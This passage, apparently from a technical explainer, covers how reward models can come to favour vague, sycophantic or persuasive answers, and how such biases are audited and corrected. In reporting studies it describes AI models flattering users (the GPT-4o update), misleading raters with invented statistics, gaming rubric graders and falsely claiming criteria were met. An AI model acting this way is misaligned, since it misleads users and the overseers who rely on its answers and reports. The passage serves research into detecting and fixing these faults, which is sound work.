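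Shapira and colleagues got a clearer result by measuring the reward model's preference on each prompt. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the prompts where correction scored higher. This is the best evidence that a reward model's preference predicts whether a language model will become more or less sycophantic, although the replies came from a model instructed to agree or correct.

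More recent measurements support a link with training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models. The habit of dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent after the first round of training on text but present in every checkpoint from later training. Later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward model.

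The best-known deployed case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

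OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

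OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the update. Because the model had learned partly from users' approval, the trial users' approval wasn't an independent check on it.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The feedback also came from users rather than raters. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer about their own life, often before they know whether the advice works. The home baker could thank ChatGPT for a reassuring, empty reply and discover the problem only with the next loaf. Training on this feedback might therefore reward vague answers too, but OpenAI's account doesn't address that.

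### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can win people's approval without improving the answers. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters hired through Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

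For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general votes from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) and one trained on judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
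|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. On the reading questions, the raters did only slightly better than chance before the model was trained on the task-specific judgments, and worse than chance afterward. They used their full three minutes both times, so they hadn't become careless.

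The trained models persuaded raters with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves, which is close to the opposite of vagueness. When raters can't check the facts, false detail can win more approval than a vague answer.

But the experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. The language model saw only the first few hundred tokens, which weren't enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Both models had little chance of learning which answers were correct, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

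Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passages, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. When they kept those changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests the missing text had been the main obstacle. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the corrected model's remaining errors would have fooled raters.

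Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give both models the relevant information, but better evidence about what happens when the judge lacks it. A reward model that never sees the passage is in much the same position as the GlobalLogic rater who had to check astrophysics answers without knowing the subject.

### Vagueness itself

None of these experiments on length, flattery and persuasion counted vague answers. They show that training can amplify a preference, though the flattery results show that it sometimes doesn't. Applying these findings to vagueness is an inference.

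The evidence on vagueness covers only part of this process. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored vague answers higher in about 61% of pairs, but the experiment didn't train a language model on those scores. The 61% can't replace the 55% in the formula, because it measures how often vague answers scored higher, and the formula depends on the size of the lead. If the typical lead were a hundredth of a point, training with a penalty of 0.1 would hardly change the model's style. The starting point is also uncertain. Large models seem to favour specific completions before chatbot training, and a style that is rare at the start needs a larger increase to become common.

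The closest result for a trained model comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who saw padding when they rewarded factual precision, but their reward involved no human preferences. None of this work directly measures the full path for vagueness, from raters' choices through a reward model to a trained model's answers.

Researchers could measure this effect fairly simply by training several copies of a language model against the same reward model with different drift penalties, then counting the checkable claims in each copy's answers. If the cause is that the reward model gives vague answers higher scores, halving the penalty should roughly square the factor by which training raises the odds of a vague answer.

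## Testing for a reward on vagueness and correcting it

A developer whose model gives vague answers can change the rater instructions, the preference data or the reward model. To choose between them, the developer needs an audit that measures how often people prefer the vaguer of two otherwise similar answers, and how often the reward model scores it higher.

### Building and judging the pairs

The steps below follow Bharadwaj and colleagues, with changes to deal with the weaknesses in their test of vagueness.

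1. Collect questions that call for a definite answer, such as the baker's. Leave out requests for an overview, because a broad answer may deserve to win those.
2. Have a language model answer each question and rewrite the answer twice, first to be vaguer and then to be specific again at about the same length. Keep only the two rewrites.
3. Give both versions the same formatting, and read a sample to check that they differ mainly in vagueness.
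4. Show each pair in random order to at least three people, who pick a version or declare a tie and write down why.
5. Score both versions with the reward model.

Comparing two rewrites prevents a judge's liking for the rewriter's habits, such as a friendly last sentence, from looking like a liking for vagueness.

Reading a sample also catches mistakes in the rewriting prompts. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' appendix, the prompt for removing list formatting is a copy of the one for removing flattery, though this may be only a misprint.

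The researchers paid their Prolific participants $1 per submission (about $15 an hour) and limited each to three pairs. At that rate, three judgments on each of 100 pairs cost about $300. An audit of a company's own data needs judgments from both the raters who produce the data, working under their usual instructions and deadlines, and a panel with the time and knowledge to check the answers.

### Skew, miscalibration and the margin of error

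For each pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model scores the vague version higher and 0 if it doesn't. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the people chose the vague version and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

The reward model's skew should match the human skew (the average of $h_i$), not 50%. The two skews can match even when the model and people favor the vague version in different pairs, and miscalibration detects this. Suppose people choose the vague version in 20 pairs out of 100, and the reward model scores the vague version higher in 20 different pairs. Both skews are 20%, but the model's ranking differs from people's choice in 40 pairs, so its miscalibration is 40%.

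A reward model can't reach zero miscalibration, because people disagree with each other. In the vagueness test, about 14% of individual judgments went against the majority for their pair, so a reward model with a miscalibration near 15% would do about as well as one of the judges.

The 95% margin of error for a skew of $p$ measured on $N$ pairs is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The published 61% skew came from 100 pairs, so its margin is about 10 points either way. With 400 pairs it would be about 5 points, and with 1,000 about 3. Scoring text with a reward model is inexpensive, so an auditor can run thousands of pairs through the model and pay people to judge a random few hundred. This will give a precise estimate of the skew, but the estimate of miscalibration will have a wider margin because it relies on the smaller sample.

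Comparing the choices of the working raters, the panel and the reward model helps to locate the fault. If the working raters choose vague answers much more often than the panel does, the developer should start with the raters' instructions and deadlines. If both groups reject vague answers but the reward model scores them above specific ones, new instructions are unlikely to help, and the data or the reward model needs correcting.

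### Instructions: separating "unsure" from "uninformative"

Under a specificity criterion, raters prefer the answer with more relevant, checkable claims. This criterion alone could reward invented detail, so the instructions should also tell raters to check a few of the claims and weigh any error by the harm it would do. Raters who reject every answer that contains an error will keep favouring answers that claim nothing.

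Doubt needs a separate question. Raters could answer two:

- Does the answer leave out something this person needs?
- Does the answer express doubt, and if so, is it clear what the doubt is about?

The vague reply to the baker would fail only the first question, which a single scale for "helpfulness" or "confidence" could hide.

The closest evidence that such wording might work comes from AI judges. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed in the values they expressed or in style, including how confident they sounded. They asked six models, including two trained reward models, to pick the answer an imaginary user would want. Without a description of the user, the models favoured long and confident answers. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% to about 75% when it received the user's full profile, which had around 200 statements about values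 and four about style. When only the relevant preferences were provided, accuracy passed 99%.

This suggests that a short instruction about the quality being judged works better than a long document that contains the same instruction. The 99% figure is inflated, however, because the researchers kept only the conversations on which another model, GPT-4.1, chose correctly when given the relevant preferences. The test also varied confidence, not vagueness, and people may respond to instructions differently than models do.

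A company can test its wording of a new criterion by giving it to a random half of its raters and comparing the skew in the two halves' judgments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, the company needs about 350 judgments from each half, which is a small job for a workforce of hundreds.

### Data: adding pairs in which the vague answer loses

Counterfactual data augmentation adds artificial training examples that break a misleading pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the Skywork data for pairs in which neither answer was vague. They had GPT-4o make the losing answer vaguer and kept the original winner. They made 1,000 such pairs and trained the reward models further on them. They repeated the process separately for the other four features, with 500 to 1,000 pairs for each.

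The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature corrected | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
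| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

The skew for vagueness fell the most, from about 61% to about 31%, and even the smallest reduction in each interval is a real improvement. The intervals assume separate samples before and after correction, but both sets of results come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

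Miscalibration rose slightly for flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%) and list formatting (from 12.6% to 17.3%). Before the correction, the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and chose lists about as often, so the correction moved them away from human judgment. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but they show why an auditor should measure the human skew before deciding to correct a feature.

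Developers can also correct several features at once. With 500 pairs each for vagueness, jargon and length, the skew towards vague answers fell to 38.5% and miscalibration on vagueness fell by 17.9 points, while performance on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%.

The main doubt about these results is that GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both the training pairs and the test, using the same prompt. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of vagueness, with its stock phrases and labelled headings. Vague answers written by people or a different model would be a harder test. The training pairs also don't isolate vagueness, because the losing answer was already worse before GPT-4o rewrote it. Pairing the winning answer with a vague rewrite of itself would isolate vagueness better.

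This method works only for faults that someone has thought to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to automate the search. A model proposes features that might explain a reward model's choices, and the researchers discard those that reflect real quality. They then add the remaining features to losing answers and train the reward model on the new pairs.

### Reward model: removing the direction that tracks hedging

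Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Before its last layer produces a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers took these lists for many answers in the hedged and plain versions from their test of uncertainty. They averaged the lists for each version, subtracted the plain average from the hedged one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that tracks hedging. For any new answer with internal numbers $h$, they removed the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

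$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes all of it. Suppose a toy version has two numbers, the first tracking hedging and the second tracking correctness, and the last layer multiplies them by −0.8 and 0.5 and adds the results. A correct but hedged answer with the numbers (3, 2) scores −1.4, and the same answer stated plainly, with the numbers (−1, 2), scores 1.8. With the first number removed, both score 1.0.

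The correction reduced the penalty on hedging in all five reward models tested. Afterwards, each model still tended to prefer the direct version of an answer when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and preferred the hedged version when it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1%. On that test, the answers that the corrected models newly preferred expressed more uncertainty, according to ratings by GPT-5.1, which didn't judge whether the uncertainty was justified.

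Removing too much of the component can discard useful information. In a second experiment, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had picked the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the whole component raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation started at 0.35, stayed there when the researchers removed half of the component, and dropped to 0.13 when they removed it all. The amount removed therefore needs tuning for each model.

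The method failed on flattery, which the researchers measured as agreement with an answer the user had suggested. Even on questions they otherwise got right, the reward models favoured the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement with the user and correctness seem to overlap too much inside these models for one direction to separate them.

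Vagueness may be more like flattery than hedging. A stock hedge is a fixed phrase, whereas a vague answer covers many aspects of a subject, and good coverage is often a merit. The audit's pairs would provide the two averages needed to find a direction for vagueness. Testing on a second set of pairs would show whether removing that direction reduces the skew without reducing accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a more targeted alternative, which finds the neurons most correlated with a bias and intervenes only on those.

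### Rubrics: scoring the content directly

Instead of repairing a reward model, a developer can replace it with a rubric for each prompt and an AI grader that checks which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes the answer should avoid. With those weights, three of the replies from the first section might score as follows on a rubric for the baker's question.

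| Criterion | Weight | Specific | Specific, with stated uncertainty | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the short rise at 18 °C as the likely cause | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains how to tell when the dough is ready | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions the condition of the starter | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Makes no false claims about baking | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.90** | **0.76** | **0.31** |

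The uncertain reply loses points for failing to describe when the dough is ready, but not for its hedges. The vague reply still gets 0.31 for making no false claims, so it keeps part of its old advantage. But the specific reply would still win with one false detail, scoring 0.59, whereas a strict rater comparing the two might reject it outright.

Rubrics can include exact figures. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, on treating a patient's severe acidosis, the answer must recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. An answer that only says to correct the imbalance carefully can't meet that criterion.

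To compare rewards, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model several times and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. In the rubric runs below, the AI grader read the criteria and gave one overall score instead of adding up points.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
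| AI grader's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert knowledge clearly helped, but it could come from a good reference answer as well as from an expert-written rubric. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. A rubric that would suit any question does little to reward a model for addressing the specific question it was asked.

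These gains are probably somewhat inflated, since GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, and a model may learn to write whatever its grader scores highly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, provides wider evidence. It describes training in which expert-written rubrics served as rewards for following complex instructions, and models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters also improved on unfamiliar benchmarks.

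Expert time is expensive, but even a small amount can be very useful. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade roughly 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four criteria, including specificity, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Before training, they checked that an AI grader using these criteria ranked strong and weak queries as the experts did.

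Training relies on differences in reward among several attempts at the same prompt. A pass-or-fail reward gave attempts different scores in 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% for the graded reward, which combined the rubric with an automatic measure of search quality. The graded reward improved search results by up to about 6%. Search queries are much shorter than answers, but the check against expert grades would be easy to apply to a rubric for advice.

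### How models game rubrics, and how AI graders misapply them

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished the problem of a grader that misapplies the rubric from that of a rubric that leaves out something important. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the grades.

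With the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a fifth of the 53,447 wrong credits, the grader accepted a mention of the general topic instead of the precise claim.

That error allows vague answers to be rewarded again. If the baker reads only that "your kitchen temperature and your timing both play a part", a lenient grader might count this as naming the short rise at 18 °C, which would increase the reply's score from 0.31 to 0.66.

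Models can also learn to assert that they have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric even when the requested explanation was missing. The researchers regraded such answers with a grader that had to quote supporting text whenever it gave credit. Developers could build that requirement into training, since the grader would then have to find the claim itself in the answer, not just a mention of the topic.

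Better grading doesn't fix a rubric with gaps. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed a panel of AI models the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded accuracy or avoiding a fault. The answers had grown longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. These results come from AI judges and a single run of each training setup, but the drop in conciseness is large.

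A rubric can therefore replace vague answers with bloated ones. It can also favour generic answers, because it adds up points across criteria. Suppose the baker's rubric had two additional important criteria, one for working the dough and one for heating the oven. The generic reply in the first section ("Use an active starter, work the dough well…") would score 0.77 despite missing the diagnosis, while the specific reply, which contains it, would score 0.60.

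*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same kind of trade-off in medical advice. Training on summed criteria raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which tested whether it got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what changed the reward. Naming a concrete item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation subtracted only 0.9.

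To fix this, they grouped the criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit. This raised the physician-criteria score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and the rubric score rose to 35.0.

The baker's rubric could put the diagnosis and the sign that the dough is ready in one group, and the starter, the dough and the oven in another. The generic and specific replies would then tie at 0.60, because points still add up across groups. If a failure clause cancelled the second group's points for any answer that ignores the baker's own details, the generic reply would drop to 0.21.

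Two other proposals make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues object that removing one fault from a reward may push the language model towards another, a problem they call reward bias substitution. This objection applies to every remedy here. The features that reward models wrongly favour often occur together, so a language model that can no longer use one to raise its reward may use another.

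Researchers used a modern reward model to train a small Llama model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, four times each. Average answers shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strong one, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

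A likely reason for the rise in confidence is that hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them. Reward models also already score hedged answers lower. Shorter answers may also have left the model fewer words in which to work out the facts. If so, the loss of accuracy and the rise in confidence would be partly separate effects.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, they keep the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and change only the starting language model. The test results are identical in all four cases, but training succeeds cleanly in one, succeeds with a new bias in another, and makes the answers worse in the other two. The outcome depends on which features occur together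 in the language model's own writing, and a fixed test set doesn't contain that information.

The proof applies to the vagueness and hedging corrections described above because the researchers tested both only on fixed sets of answers. The separate corrections by Bharadwaj and colleagues also don't show whether fixing vagueness changed the preference for flattery.

Fein and colleagues' work on removing directions partly answers the objection, which three of them also helped to write. They tested their correction for length by having a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and keeping the one that the corrected reward model scored highest. On general prompts, the chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models in a comparison that adjusted for length. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. A correction can therefore still work when a reward model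 chooses among a language model's own answers, though they didn't measure confidence or flattery in this test.

The objection also concerns what a test can establish, which is a separate question from how often corrections fail. The training experiment used one small model and a blunt penalty, and flattery didn't change significantly. Still, Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend testing each correction with at least two different language models and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers.

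If correcting the reward on vagueness creates a new problem, the most likely one is false detail, because a model can earn a reward for specific claims by inventing them. A developer could have two language models write 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, then compare the answers chosen by the original and corrected reward models. People or a fact-checking program would count the checkable claims in each answer and the share that are true. If the corrected reward model's choices contain more claims but a smaller share are true, the correction has replaced vagueness with false detail.
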